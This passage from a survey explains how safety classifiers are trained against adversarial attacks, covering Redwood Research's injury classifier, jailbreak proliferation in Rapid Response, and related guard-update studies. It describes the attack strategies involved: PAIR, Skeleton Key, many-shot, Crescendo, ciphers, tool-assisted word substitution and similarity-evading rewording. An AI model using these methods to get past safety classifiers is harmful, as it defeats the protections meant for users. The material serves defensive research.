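- Harmless: "Tell the sailor how to mend sails."
- Harmless: "Tell the sailor how to mend nets."

"Bake" and "cabin boy" get a weight of 1, and "mend" and "sailor" get −1. The weight of "sailor" is an accident, since sailors can ask about cooking too. The developer then adds one paraphrase of each text. The harmful ones begin "Show the young sailor how to bake", and the harmless ones begin "Show the deckhand how to mend". Half of the texts in each class now contain "sailor", so its weight becomes 0. The weight of "cabin boy" falls to 0.5, and "bake" stays at 1.

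| New text | Correct label | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the sailor how to bake rolls. | Harmful | 0 (passed) | 1 (blocked) |
| Tell the sailor how to boil soup. | Harmful | −1 (passed) | 0 (passed) |
| Tell the cabin boy how to read. | Harmless | 1 (blocked) | 0.5 (blocked) |

The paraphrases correct the first mistake because it came from an accident of wording. They cannot teach the classifier anything about "boil" or "soup", because no faithful rewrite of a question about baking bread or pies contains those words. The third mistake comes from an accident of meaning, because every harmful seed addresses a boy. Every faithful rewrite does too, so a thousand paraphrases would not correct it. Adding a single harmless text addressed to the cabin boy would reduce it.

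The developer also has to rewrite both classes here, or "show" would itself become a sign of harm.

The mathematics behind this second benefit concerns invariance, which means that a classifier's output stays the same when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, considered any quantity computed from an example, such as a classifier's loss on it. They split its variance into two parts:

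total variance = variance between the families' averages + average variance within a family.

Here a family is every version of an example that the permitted transformations can produce. Averaging a quantity over each family removes the variation within families and leaves the overall mean unchanged. Training on all the variants averages the loss in this way, so the loss estimate becomes less noisy without becoming biased.

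The gain therefore depends on how sensitive the classifier is to the transformations. If wording accounts for 40% of the variance in the loss, averaging over wordings can remove that 40%, but if it accounts for only 2% because the classifier already handles rewording well, there is little to remove. The share that averaging removes is 1 − *r*, which gives the ceiling of *n*/*r* in the survey formula.

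*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) analyzes classifiers based on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two examples are. For these classifiers, training on transformed data has roughly the same effect as averaging each example's features over its transformed versions and penalizing variation between those versions. The toy classifier shows the averaging, since "sailor" lost its weight once it appeared equally often in both classes.

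Chen and colleagues found that averaging adds no bias if the transformed data has the same distribution as the original data. Mirror images of photographs come close to meeting this condition. Machine paraphrases often don't, because language models tend to produce certain phrasings and sometimes change the meaning. When the distributions differ, Chen and colleagues found that averaging still lowers the variance but adds a bias that depends on how far the transformed data is from the original. With enough seeds, the variance is small anyway and the added bias can outweigh the reduction in variance. This may be why the widest set of image alterations became less useful as the number of real images grew.

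### Why robust learning needs more independent examples

Theory also suggests that a classifier needs more independent examples to withstand attacks than to handle ordinary inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple model in which each of two classes is a cloud of points in *d* dimensions, with the clouds centred at opposite points. Each coordinate is a weak clue to the class. A classifier can learn from a single example to sort ordinary points with at most 1% error, because it adds up the clues and its mistakes about individual ones mostly cancel out.

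An attacker who can shift every coordinate by a small amount ε can push each one in the direction that hurts the classifier most, so the mistakes no longer cancel. Schmidt and colleagues showed that a number of examples proportional to ε²√*d* is then enough, and that no learning method can succeed with many fewer. For a fixed ε, a problem with 100 times as many dimensions needs about ten times as many examples. The number of extra examples needed for robust learning depends on the data. In a second model, where every feature is +1 or −1, a simple non-linear classifier needed no more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

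Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, is closer to the developer's problem. During training, a program kept searching for the small change to each image that most increased the network's loss, so the network saw a practically unlimited supply of variants aimed at its current weaknesses. It learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack. On new images, it was right 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% of the time with one. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have been too small for robust learning, in which case the network needed new images rather than more variants of the old ones.

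This seems to conflict with the success of altered images in the experiments by Geiping and colleagues, but the corruptions in that test did not depend on the classifier. The attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment looked for the worst change to each image. People trying to get past a safety classifier behave more like that attacker, since they keep rewording a prompt until something works.

The numbers do not apply to text, because rewording is much less constrained than the attacks in this theory. There, a limit of ε defines exactly which changes the attacker may make, all of them leave the correct label unchanged, and a program can efficiently search them for one that fools the classifier. Nobody can list every rewording of a sentence or guarantee that each one keeps its label, and an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. This probably makes it harder to cover the possible attacks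 with variants of a fixed set of seeds.

### What pretrained models already know

The toy classifier could not connect "boil" with "bake" because its only information about language came from its training texts. Modern safety classifiers start from language models that have already learned which words and sentences have similar meanings from huge amounts of text, so they should gain less from paraphrases.

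The evidence on ordinary text classification mostly supports this. In *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?* (2021), word-level edits improved small pretrained models less than they improved a network without pretraining. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) tested word edits and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) on three pretrained models and six datasets. Neither method helped consistently, even with little training data.

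Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, added a useful control, which was to repeat the original examples without any changes. They trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on five tasks such as sorting film reviews and voice commands. Their average scores (accuracy or F1, depending on the task) were:

| Added to the training data | Starting from 10 examples | Starting from 20 examples |
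|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New examples by GPT-3.5, which saw three real ones | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Further real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Paraphrases helped about as much as copies, as expected if *r* is close to 1. Piedboeuf and Langlais argue that earlier studies found gains from paraphrasing because they trained their comparison models too briefly, so the extra rows helped by providing more training. With longer training and better settings, BERT scored 66.8 on voice commands without any added data, up from the 48.6 reported in earlier work. It is unclear how much text was added, because the paper describes adding ten texts per original in these experiments, but the caption of its results table gives a ratio of one.

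These studies are a limited guide to adversarial examples because their test texts were ordinary. A model's weakness on a few unusual phrasings hardly affected its score, but an attacker looks for exactly those phrasings. Adversarial examples are also, by definition, texts that the classifier's knowledge of language was not enough to classify correctly, so a classifier that is insensitive to wording in general could still be sensitive to it on texts close to the seed examples.

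There is some evidence that safety classifiers in particular can still learn from paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* found that guards often changed their verdict on a paraphrase, then trained the same guards to be more consistent. A language model paraphrased each response in the training data, and the training pulled the guard's scores for all versions towards a common target, without human labels. The paper measured the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, averaged across responses that the guard had rated safe, unsafe and uncertain. This share fell from 45% to 25% for the larger of two Llama Guard models and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian, a guard from IBM. Both also became about two percentage points more accurate on BeaverTails.

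When the training target was the average score of each set of paraphrases, the guards became consistent mainly by rating more texts as safe, and their accuracy fell. A target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores in the set gave better results.

They also tested the guards on styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among responses that Llama Guard had confidently rated unsafe, the share whose verdict changed in at least one new style fell from 58% to 37%. Among those it had confidently rated safe, the share rose from 6% to 10%. For Granite Guardian, the share fell from 20% to 17% among responses rated unsafe and rose from 19% to 27% among those rated safe. This is weak evidence that the guards had learned to ignore style, because a stricter threshold could also make a guard pass fewer restyled unsafe responses and block more restyled safe ones.

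## Redwood Research's injury classifier and its 12,514 paraphrases

The studies of BERT tested paraphrases on ordinary text, but Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tested them against people trying to fool the classifier. They collected adversarial examples by hand, had GPT-3 write about eight paraphrases of each, and paid contractors to attack classifiers trained with and without the paraphrases. Their 2022 project is the closest early test of whether multiplying adversarial examples helps. But they did not design it to measure paraphrasing alone, and the most direct evidence about paraphrasing appears only as a bar in a chart.

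### A filter for story sentences

The system had two models, a generator and a classifier. The generator read three sentences of a fan fiction story and wrote a fourth. The classifier scored the new sentence for injury, and if the score was above the threshold, the generator tried again, up to 100 times. Injury was a stand-in for catastrophic behaviour that an AI system must never show. Ziegler and colleagues chose it because non-experts can recognise an injury and a fairly small model can learn to. Their classifier was DeBERTa V3, a language model with 304 million parameters, far smaller than GPT-3.

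Redwood defined injury broadly. A sentence counted if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. Illness and death counted too, and any of these could be implied. In one test story, a character says that she won't die forgotten, and the story continues, "She sighed. 'Not like Alex.'" This counts as injurious because it implies that Alex is dead. Contractors could therefore beat the classifier by hinting at an injury instead of describing one.

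Ziegler and colleagues made the threshold as strict as they could without people noticeably preferring unfiltered sentences to filtered ones in comparisons. They ended up with thresholds of about 0.2%, so the classifier blocked any sentence that scored higher. It also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be useless. The classifier's low miss rates on ordinary stories are therefore a poor guide to what a commercial safety classifier could achieve.

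### Three sources of adversarial examples

The ordinary training data contained 166,210 snippets, each with three story sentences and a continuation. Labellers judged 10% of them injurious. Injuries are rarer than that in fan fiction, so the researchers used simple word rules to find violent passages. One rule matched "sliced" near a word for a weapon but not near a word for food.

They then collected adversarial examples in three ways:

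| Source | Snippets | Share judged injurious | Injurious snippets (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | 2,630 |
| Rewritten by hand with software tools | 4,904 | 62% | 3,040 |

GPT-3 produced 8.4 paraphrases per hand-written snippet, but only about 3.8 injurious paraphrases per injurious hand-written snippet. Using the total number of paraphrases to measure the gain in injurious examples would overstate it by a factor of more than two.

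Redwood may have trained the classifier to block somewhat more examples than the table suggests. Labellers could also answer "unsure", and Redwood treated those snippets as injurious in training. The percentages above probably leave them out, since Redwood later reported 79% rather than 62% for the rewrites made with tools.

The paraphrases also changed more than the surface wording. The prompt asked GPT-3 to change the names and details but keep the key events and, above all, any injury implied in the last sentence. In one of the prompt's four worked examples, a villain who gets a machete in the back becomes a different character who is stabbed in the side. Rewrites like this fall between the "paraphrase" and "same strategy, new request" rungs of the ladder, because they keep the way of describing an injury but change the people and the scene. The classifier would probably have learned less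 from paraphrases that changed only the wording.

People had to label every paraphrase, so the method saved labour only because labelling is quick. Ziegler told the podcast host Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that people can check whether a text contains an injury much faster than they can write one that fools the classifier. If a label took 30 seconds, an invented figure, checking all 12,514 paraphrases would take about 104 hours, or 2.4 minutes for each injurious one. Contractors could write about 310 new adversarial examples in that time, at 20 minutes each. By the formula for effective sample size, the injurious paraphrases would equal about 130 new examples if *r* were 0.8 and about 450 if it were 0.5, so paraphrasing could have been a worse or a better use of the time than writing new examples.

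One objection to using GPT-3 is that the classifier was learning from a much larger model, which developers of the most powerful models could not do. Ziegler and colleagues consider this a minor problem. So few of the paraphrases were injurious that people had to supply the correct labels, and the researchers think the method worked because people could check paraphrases quickly, not because GPT-3 could already do the task.

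For the third source, contractors started from existing injurious snippets and edited them to lower the score. They could click on any word to see plausible replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the score. The software also highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Contractors did not have to invent a whole story, but they still had to judge which replacements left the injury in place. At first, labellers gave a clear "yes" to only 40% of the rewrites. The researchers showed contractors the labels for some of their work, and by the end the share had risen to 70%.

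### Four classifiers with equal amounts of data

Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers for the final comparison. They trained the baseline only on ordinary snippets. They added the hand-written adversarial examples for "+manual", then the paraphrases for "+paraphrases", and then the tool-assisted examples for "+tool-assisted", keeping the earlier additions each time. Every classifier trained on 166,210 snippets, because the researchers removed one random ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added. The "+tool-assisted" training set contained 147,300 ordinary snippets and 18,910 adversarial ones.

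The paraphrases replaced 7.5% of the rows instead of adding to them, so the total stayed fixed. This rules out the explanation that Piedboeuf and Langlais gave for earlier gains from paraphrasing. Repeating the injurious snippets also kept the two classes nearly equal in size, so injury was about equally common in each classifier's training data.

For each of the four, the researchers trained 25 versions with different settings and random seeds, and kept the one that missed the fewest injuries in a validation set of ordinary and adversarial snippets. Each row of the results therefore describes a single model, and the results don't show how much the numbers would change if they repeated the whole process.

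| Classifier | Injuries missed in ordinary stories | False positive rate | Minutes to find a failure, with tools | Average severity of failures (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 13 | 6.0 |
| +manual | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | In a chart only | 6.3 |
| +paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | In a chart only | 5.5 |
| +tool-assisted | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 26 | 4.6 |

The misses in ordinary stories are almost no evidence of whether adversarial training helped. The baseline missed only two injuries, so there was little room to improve, and chance could easily produce a difference between two and three. A count of two is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.2 to 7. All four classifiers missed the snippet in which someone mentions a "past life". Of the four snippets that at least one classifier missed, the researchers considered only the one about Alex clearly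 injurious.

The test was, however, able to detect serious damage from replacing more than a tenth of the ordinary training data with strange, contrived stories, and it found none. About 2.4% of the generator's unfiltered sentences were injurious. The researchers estimated that filtering with any of the four classifiers reduced this to between 0.002% and 0.005%, although the error bars extended down to zero.

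The final classifier had the lowest false positive rate of the four, so if it was harder to fool, this was not because it blocked more harmless text. But adding the paraphrases raised the false positive rate from 27.0% to 27.8%, a small increase but more than sampling error would explain. Some of any improvement at that step could therefore come from the classifier being slightly stricter.

### Attacker time

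When a classifier misses two sentences in a test of 100,033, random testing cannot show whether the next version is better. Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured attacker time, the average time a person needs to find a text the classifier wrongly passes. Attackers look for weak spots, so attacker time can show differences between classifiers that would take millions of random texts to detect.

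For this test, contractors used the editing software on injurious sentences written by the generator. For 14 days, the researchers assigned each contractor a new classifier each day, in random order and without identifying it. They also rescaled the scores so that the target always looked like 5%, whatever the real threshold was. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other people checked whether each submitted text was still injurious, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers divided the total time by the number of confirmed failures.

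Contractors using the tools needed 13 minutes per failure against the baseline (95% confidence interval 12 to 14) and 26 minutes against the final classifier (24 to 29). In a smaller test, contractors without the tools needed 20 minutes against the baseline and 44 against the final classifier, an increase by a factor of 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5). The similar increase is reassuring because the final classifier had trained on rewrites made with the tools and might have been harder to fool only for people who used them.

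Doubling the time needed to find a failure is a real but modest gain. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tools would find about 18 failures in the final classifier, compared with 37 in the baseline. Finding one failure would still take less than an hour on average.

Attacker time also depends on who attacks and how. In an informal test, a single contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tools and one failure in three and a half hours without them, which suggested that the tools made attacks ten times faster. In the larger comparison, the tools made attacks 1.5 times faster against the baseline and 1.7 times faster against the final classifier. A figure in minutes therefore means little on its own, and even a comparison between two classifiers needs many hours from several attackers.

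The average also doesn't show how bad the failures are. A classifier that now passes only vague hints has improved, even if attackers find the hints just as quickly. To check this, one researcher rated the severity of ten failures from each classifier, without knowing which classifier had passed them. Severity meant both how serious the injury was and how likely it was that the text described one. The average ratings in the table fall from 6.0 to 4.6. The worst failure in the baseline's sample revealed that the narrator had lost a hand, while the worst in the final classifier's sample only implied that a character's father was dead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each sample had only ten texts and the error bars extend more than a point in either direction.

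Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the failures found in the other three. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones, but the examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. It appears that adversarial training fixed some weaknesses and introduced few new ones. If it had only replaced old weaknesses with new ones, the earlier classifiers would have caught many of the examples that the final one missed.

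### The contribution of the paraphrases

All these comparisons are clearest between the first classifier and the last, which differ by three sources of data. For the paraphrases, the relevant step is from "+manual" to "+paraphrases". Ziegler and colleagues write that each successive classifier took longer to fool, so the paraphrases seem to have helped. But the minutes for the two middle classifiers appear only as bars in a chart. From the printed numbers, we can conclude only that the paraphrases added less than the 13 minutes that all three sources added together. The test without tools covered only the first and last classifiers, so it doesn't measure the effect of the paraphrases alone.

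The numbers the paper does report for this step are weak evidence that it helped. Misses in ordinary stories fell from three to two, and the average severity of failures fell from 6.3 to 5.5, which is well within the error bars. The false positive rate rose, and this was the only change clearly larger than chance.

The contractors attacked "+paraphrases" with the editing tools, and neither it nor "+manual" had trained on text written with those tools. This makes the comparison more demanding and more informative, because if the paraphrases raised attacker time, they helped against a somewhat different attack and not just against rewordings of their own seeds.

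Even a precise figure for the step would not show how useful paraphrases are in general, because the researchers added the sources in a fixed order and each one's apparent contribution depends on what was already there. If the paraphrases and the rewrites made with tools improved the classifier in some of the same ways, the shared improvement counted toward the paraphrases because they were added first. Training a classifier on everything except the paraphrases would have shown whether they added anything beyond the other sources.

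Redwood also didn't train a classifier on 12,514 new examples written by people, or even on the few hundred that they could have written in the time it took to label the paraphrases, so we can't tell whether the money was well spent. The experiment lacked the control that Piedboeuf and Langlais used, a classifier trained on exact copies. In an earlier trial, repeating adversarial examples had a negligible effect, which hints that new wording did matter, but the researchers did not measure that trial rigorously.

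It is also unclear which paraphrases helped the classifier. About 9,900 of them were not labelled injurious. These texts resembled attacks without containing a clear injury, so they may have taught the classifier to tell injurious text from similar but harmless text. If so, a developer who kept only the harmful variants would lose part of the benefit.

### Signs of an attack instead of signs of an injury

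Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* was more critical. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it had fallen well short. It regretted the tone of its original announcement, which it now considered too positive. Ziegler also told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

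After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the editing tools to look for worse failures than the contractors had found. In about 40 minutes, he produced a passage in which a character dies gruesomely in the first few words, followed by a string of irrelevant phrases. The classifier scored it 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. This injury was unambiguous, whereas most of the contractors' examples were debatable under the broad definition of injury.

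The contractors had probably missed failures like this because they kept to what worked. Ziegler told Filan that they relied on a handful of strategies, and Ziegler and colleagues attribute the worse failures partly to the researchers' use of different strategies. GPT-3's 12,514 paraphrases changed the names, scenes and wording of the hand-written examples, but they could contain only the methods of hiding an injury that the contractors had already thought of.

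The team also found that the classifier had learned little from its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it rated more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had judged most of them injurious. Redwood Research's explanation is that the model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples.

This seems to contradict the paper's appendix, in which each classifier missed very few held-out examples from the sources it had trained on. The threshold most likely explains the difference. A score of 1% counts as harmless at a threshold of 0.5 and as injurious at 0.002. Most of the injurious rewrites must have scored between the two, so the classifier's scores for them had risen slightly but were still low.

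Redwood Research suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the attacks and flagging texts that had them more readily, without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. The attacks did leave such signs, because replacing words one at a time to lower a text's score often produced stilted English, such as a character who is "snuggly harnessed in bed". Hardly any ordinary story contains such phrases, so a classifier could learn to treat them as a warning.

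The label rates show how much a classifier could gain this way. Only 10% of ordinary snippets were injurious, compared with 62% of the rewrites made with tools. A classifier that could tell the two apart could, on that basis alone, give the rewrites about 15 times the odds of being injurious that it gives ordinary snippets. A text that used to score 0.05% would then score about 0.7%, which is about four times the threshold, so the classifier would block it without having detected any injury.

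By the same calculation, recognising the hand-written examples would multiply the odds by about 8. Recognising the paraphrases would multiply them by only about 2.4, because so few paraphrases were injurious. GPT-3's typical phrasing was also unlikely to appear in the texts that contractors edited by hand. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to doubt the gain from the last source than to doubt whatever the paraphrases contributed.

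This is still only a hypothesis. If the classifier had fully recognised the rewrites, it should have scored most of them above 0.5, but it scored almost none that high. Either it recognised them only partially, or it had learned a little about implied injuries and wasn't reacting to signs of editing at all. One way to find out is to check whether it blocks more edited texts without injuries after adversarial training, which will happen only if it reacts to signs of editing. The paper's appendix includes these false positive rates, but again only in a chart.

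### What Redwood would have done differently

The first of several changes the team proposed was to train on the worst failures. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury barely detectable. Redwood Research thinks that rewarding contractors for flagrant injuries, and giving them better tools for finding these, would have improved the classifier's chances of eliminating its worst mistakes.

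Ziegler also suggested to Filan that the definition of injury should have been narrower. Researchers could count only unmistakable injuries as failures in the final test but train the classifier to block borderline cases as well, which would leave a margin of safety. The experiment used the same broad definition for both, so the classifier had to get the most ambiguous texts right to count as reliable.

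Another proposal was to retrain much more often. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites made with tools, and the time per adversarial example then rose from 13 minutes to 22. Many contractors had found a simple trick and kept reusing it. If the team had retrained after each small batch, the classifier might soon have learned to block the familiar tricks, forcing contractors to find new ones. Repeated rounds might also have dealt with the telltale signs. Once the classifier blocked everything that looked like an attack, only texts that read like ordinary stories would get through, and training on those would have to teach it to recognize injuries.

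The threshold that contractors had to get below also dropped from 5% during collection to about 0.2% during testing. The looser limit produced more examples, but the final classifier would have blocked some of them anyway. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the training data less representative of the real failures.

A more fundamental complaint was that the task tested the wrong ability. A small model can overlook an injury because it does not understand the story. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would not learn much from this about preventing deliberate misbehaviour. Redwood Research wanted future tasks in which a system could fail only by doing something skilled. The objection matters less to a developer of safety classifiers, who needs to catch harmful text whatever the reason for missing it and can use a larger model as an obvious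 remedy. Classifiers have improved a lot since then. The system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged very little traffic, and red teamers still found few serious ways past it.

Redwood Research thought its own training choices could explain the disappointing outcome, so it does not regard the project as a clean negative result. It concluded that developers should not expect to produce robust classifiers easily through adversarial training "while making lots of mistakes", but that the experiment provides little evidence about what better execution on a more tractable task could achieve. The team moved on to simpler tasks where a program can check for failures, so it could test many more attacks and training methods without waiting for people to label the results.

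## Generating many variants of a newly observed jailbreak

Generated data gave a much clearer benefit in an experiment on jailbreaks two years after Redwood's. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reasoned that no known defence stops every attack, so they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly retrain the safety classifier to block each one and close variants of it. A developer who has just noticed a jailbreak may have only one example of it, so a language model writes many more.

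### From one jailbreak to a thousand

In proliferation, the generating model receives the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. It first summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes an attack that uses the same strategy and structure to make the new request. For the ship's cook jailbreak in the first section, the summary might be "one character in a play teaches another to cook", and the new attack might have a palace cook explain pea soup to a maid. Peng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly across different harmful requests.

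Generating variants changes the request as well as the wording, so it could help a classifier much more than paraphrasing, and the formula for effective sample size can be used to estimate how much more. Suppose, as before, that the request and other features of the seed account for 50% of the variance and the wording for 20%. If the classifier only has to recognise attacks that use this one strategy, the strategy adds no variance, so the total is 0.7. Paraphrasing a single seed can remove the 0.2 due to wording but not the 0.5 due to the seed, so any number of paraphrases is worth at most 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 independent examples. A thousand attacks with different requests could be worth up to a thousand independent examples, though they will be worth less in practice because they all imitate the same example.

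### Six strategies and one unseen variant of each

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published attack strategies. For each strategy, one test applies the kind of attack the developer has observed to new requests, and a second uses a variant the developer has not seen.

| Strategy | What the attacker does | What changes in the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Has a language model revise the prompt until it works | Some words are translated or misspelt |
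| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside a writing or coding task | The task is of another kind |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | There is a further instruction of this sort |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | There are more examples |
| Crescendo | Works towards the request over several messages | The messages are encoded |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | The code is different |

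The researchers ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests for training and on a different 100 for each test. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Llama-Guard-2-8B checked the input. Another language model judged whether the output was harmful.

The simplest defence was to fine-tune the guard on the observed jailbreaks, the generated attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat. With one observed example per strategy, this cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the observed kind of attack and more than 15 on the unseen variants. The first factor is imprecise because each test had only about 1,700 attacks across the three models, so at most about seven could have succeeded after fine-tuning. A few more or fewer successes would change the factor a lot, but the guard would still have blocked nearly all attacks of the observed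 kind.

After training, Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold so that the system refused as many harmless prompts as before, so the guard did not achieve this simply by becoming stricter. Refusals on the WildChat test rose only slightly. They caution that the guard had probably never been trained on WildChat before, so some of its good performance there may come from adapting to that dataset. Refusals of other harmless text could have risen more.

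### What the generated attacks contributed

Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of the generated attacks by varying how many they used per strategy, from 0 to 1,000, always with one observed jailbreak. When they used fewer than 1,000, they repeated the data until it was as large as the full set, so at zero the guard trained on copies of a single real jailbreak per strategy. Redwood's experiment lacked this control, which rules out the possibility that the generated attacks helped only by making training longer.

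Averaged over both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time with copies alone and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 generated attempts per strategy. Most of the remaining successes must have come from the unseen variants, because the success rate on the other test was at most 0.4% after a 240-fold cut.

The paper gives figures only for these two endpoints, plots the results in between, and doesn't specify how many generated attacks it takes for the gains to flatten. If each tenfold increase in generated attacks cut the attack success rate by the same factor, the rate would roughly halve each time, from 12% to 5.7% with 10 attacks, 2.7% with 100 and 1.3% with 1,000. The real decline may be less even, and the first few attacks probably improved the guard more than the last few hundred.

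Attack success fell further when the researchers showed the defences more real jailbreaks per strategy, even though the number of generated attempts per strategy stayed at 1,000. A second real jailbreak evidently adds something that model-generated imitations of the first one lack.

The experiment by Peng and colleagues is strong evidence that proliferation helps, but only indirect evidence that surface variation does. They did not train a guard on 1,000 paraphrases of a single request, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from new requests and how much from new wording.

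*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on where the gains flatten. It describes how the security company Sangfor updates a small guard when customers or red teams find a new threat. For a new jailbreak technique, staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into rewriting rules and apply those rules to plain requests from a pool of over 100,000, half harmful and half harmless. Each round produces about 4,000 texts.

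The system then trains on every text in the batch that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. In a round on role play, the 2,235 selected texts gave an F1 score of 98.4 out of 100, essentially the same as the 98.5 from all 4,000. The easy texts did help, since F1 dropped to 89.4 when Ming and colleagues kept only the 1,674 difficult ones. They did not try a random selection of 2,235 texts, which might have done as well.

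Some attacks may not need generated variants. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated guards on real attack prompts one at a time, for ten types of attack. Their own small guard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on new prompts of the same type, and Llama Guard needed four. Attacks that wrap every request in a fixed template were among the quickest to learn, because the test prompts contained the same template as the training prompts. Encoded attacks and attacks in a less common language took longer, and the guards often levelled off at a lower detection rate. Generated variants are more useful when an attack has no fixed wording, or when the developer wants to block variants that nobody has used yet.

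### How good the generating model has to be

*Rapid Response* calls the gains from a more capable generating model "only modest" in its introduction, but substantial for the fine-tuned guard in its analysis. Both descriptions refer to the same result. Going from the weakest generator to the strongest, in a range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, lowered attack success by about 40%, though not every step up in capability helped. That reduction is useful, but raising the number of generation attempts from zero to 1,000 lowered attack success by almost 90%. A developer with a limited budget would do better to start with many attacks from a mid-sized model.

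Peng and colleagues measured the generator's capability with a general knowledge test, which they suggest misses other things that matter. A generator may refuse to write attacks, or write attacks that are too similar to each other. It may also resemble the model that wrote the original attacks, which would make its imitations closer to the originals.

According to the paper's appendix, many of the generated attacks were unfaithful to the assigned request. It prints two of them. In one, the assigned request was for a weapon, but the generated prompt was about how to build an alarm that warns a community of emergencies. Even one of the examples that the appendix presents as faithful is about a different kind of harm from the one assigned. The paper describes no step that removed such texts before training.

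This seems compatible with the danger of wrong labels discussed earlier, because the guard had an easier task than Redwood's classifier, which had to detect a faintly implied injury. A guard can block most of these attacks by recognising the jailbreak strategy, whatever the request. If a harmless request is placed inside a jailbreak's framing and labelled harmful, the example still trains the guard to recognise that strategy.

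A guard trained on these variants may also block harmless prompts that use the same format. Peng and colleagues took all their harmless prompts from WildChat, where encoded text and elaborate instructions about warnings are probably rare, so blocking all encoded text would barely raise a guard's refusal rate in their test.

Sangfor's guard had this problem with role-play prompts. Before the update, it caught 97.4% of harmful ones but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Training on the selected texts changed these rates to 97.7% and 1.7%. Almost all of the improvement was in false positives, so a developer who tracked only missed attacks would have seen no reason to retrain. False positives probably fell because half of the new texts were harmless requests in the same role-play style.

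### Five ways to learn from the same attacks

Peng and colleagues gave the same observed and generated attacks to five defences.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks | Effect of 1,000 generated attempts | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains Llama-Guard-2-8B on them | Attack success falls from 12% to 1.3% | Best results of the five |
| Text patterns | A language model writes rules that match their wording | Attack success roughly halves | Much worse than on the observed kind |
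| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on their embeddings | Attack success roughly halves | Much worse than on the observed kind |
| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five attacks most similar to each new prompt | In a chart only | Somewhat worse than on the observed kind |
| Defensive suffix | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt that makes the model more careful | Little change | Sometimes better than on the observed kind |

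Text patterns, like fine-tuning, cut the success of the observed kind of attack by a factor of more than 15 after one example per strategy. They lost much of this advantage on unseen variants, presumably because a rule that matches certain words or symbols stops working when an attacker misspells the words or changes the code. The fine-tuned guard's performance dropped much less. All five defences made the system refuse more harmless WildChat prompts, but the increase was smallest for the fine-tuned guard, so its better results did not come from blocking more prompts in general.

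The ranking also depended on the amount of data. With no generated attacks, the defensive suffix beat both the fine-tuned guard and the text patterns. But the suffix barely improved as the number of attacks grew, and the fine-tuned guard overtook it. A developer who compared the methods on a handful of real examples would therefore have picked the suffix, even though it gained little from more examples.

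Attackers may be able to evade defences that look up similar known attacks by rewording a jailbreak until it no longer resembles any stored attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested this on a guard that uses such a lookup, by having a model swap synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts to bring their similarity to the stored ones below the cutoff. Only 1.4% of the reworded prompts obtained harmful output, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The paper tentatively attributes this drop to the rewording damaging whatever had made the jailbreaks work. But the rewording aimed only at low similarity. A determined attacker would also check which rewordings still worked and keep those, so the test probably makes the guard look stronger than it is.

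### How new the unseen variants were

Peng and colleagues call the unseen variants "out-of-distribution", but each is closely related to a strategy in the training data. The benchmark does not test entirely new strategies, which are a harder problem.

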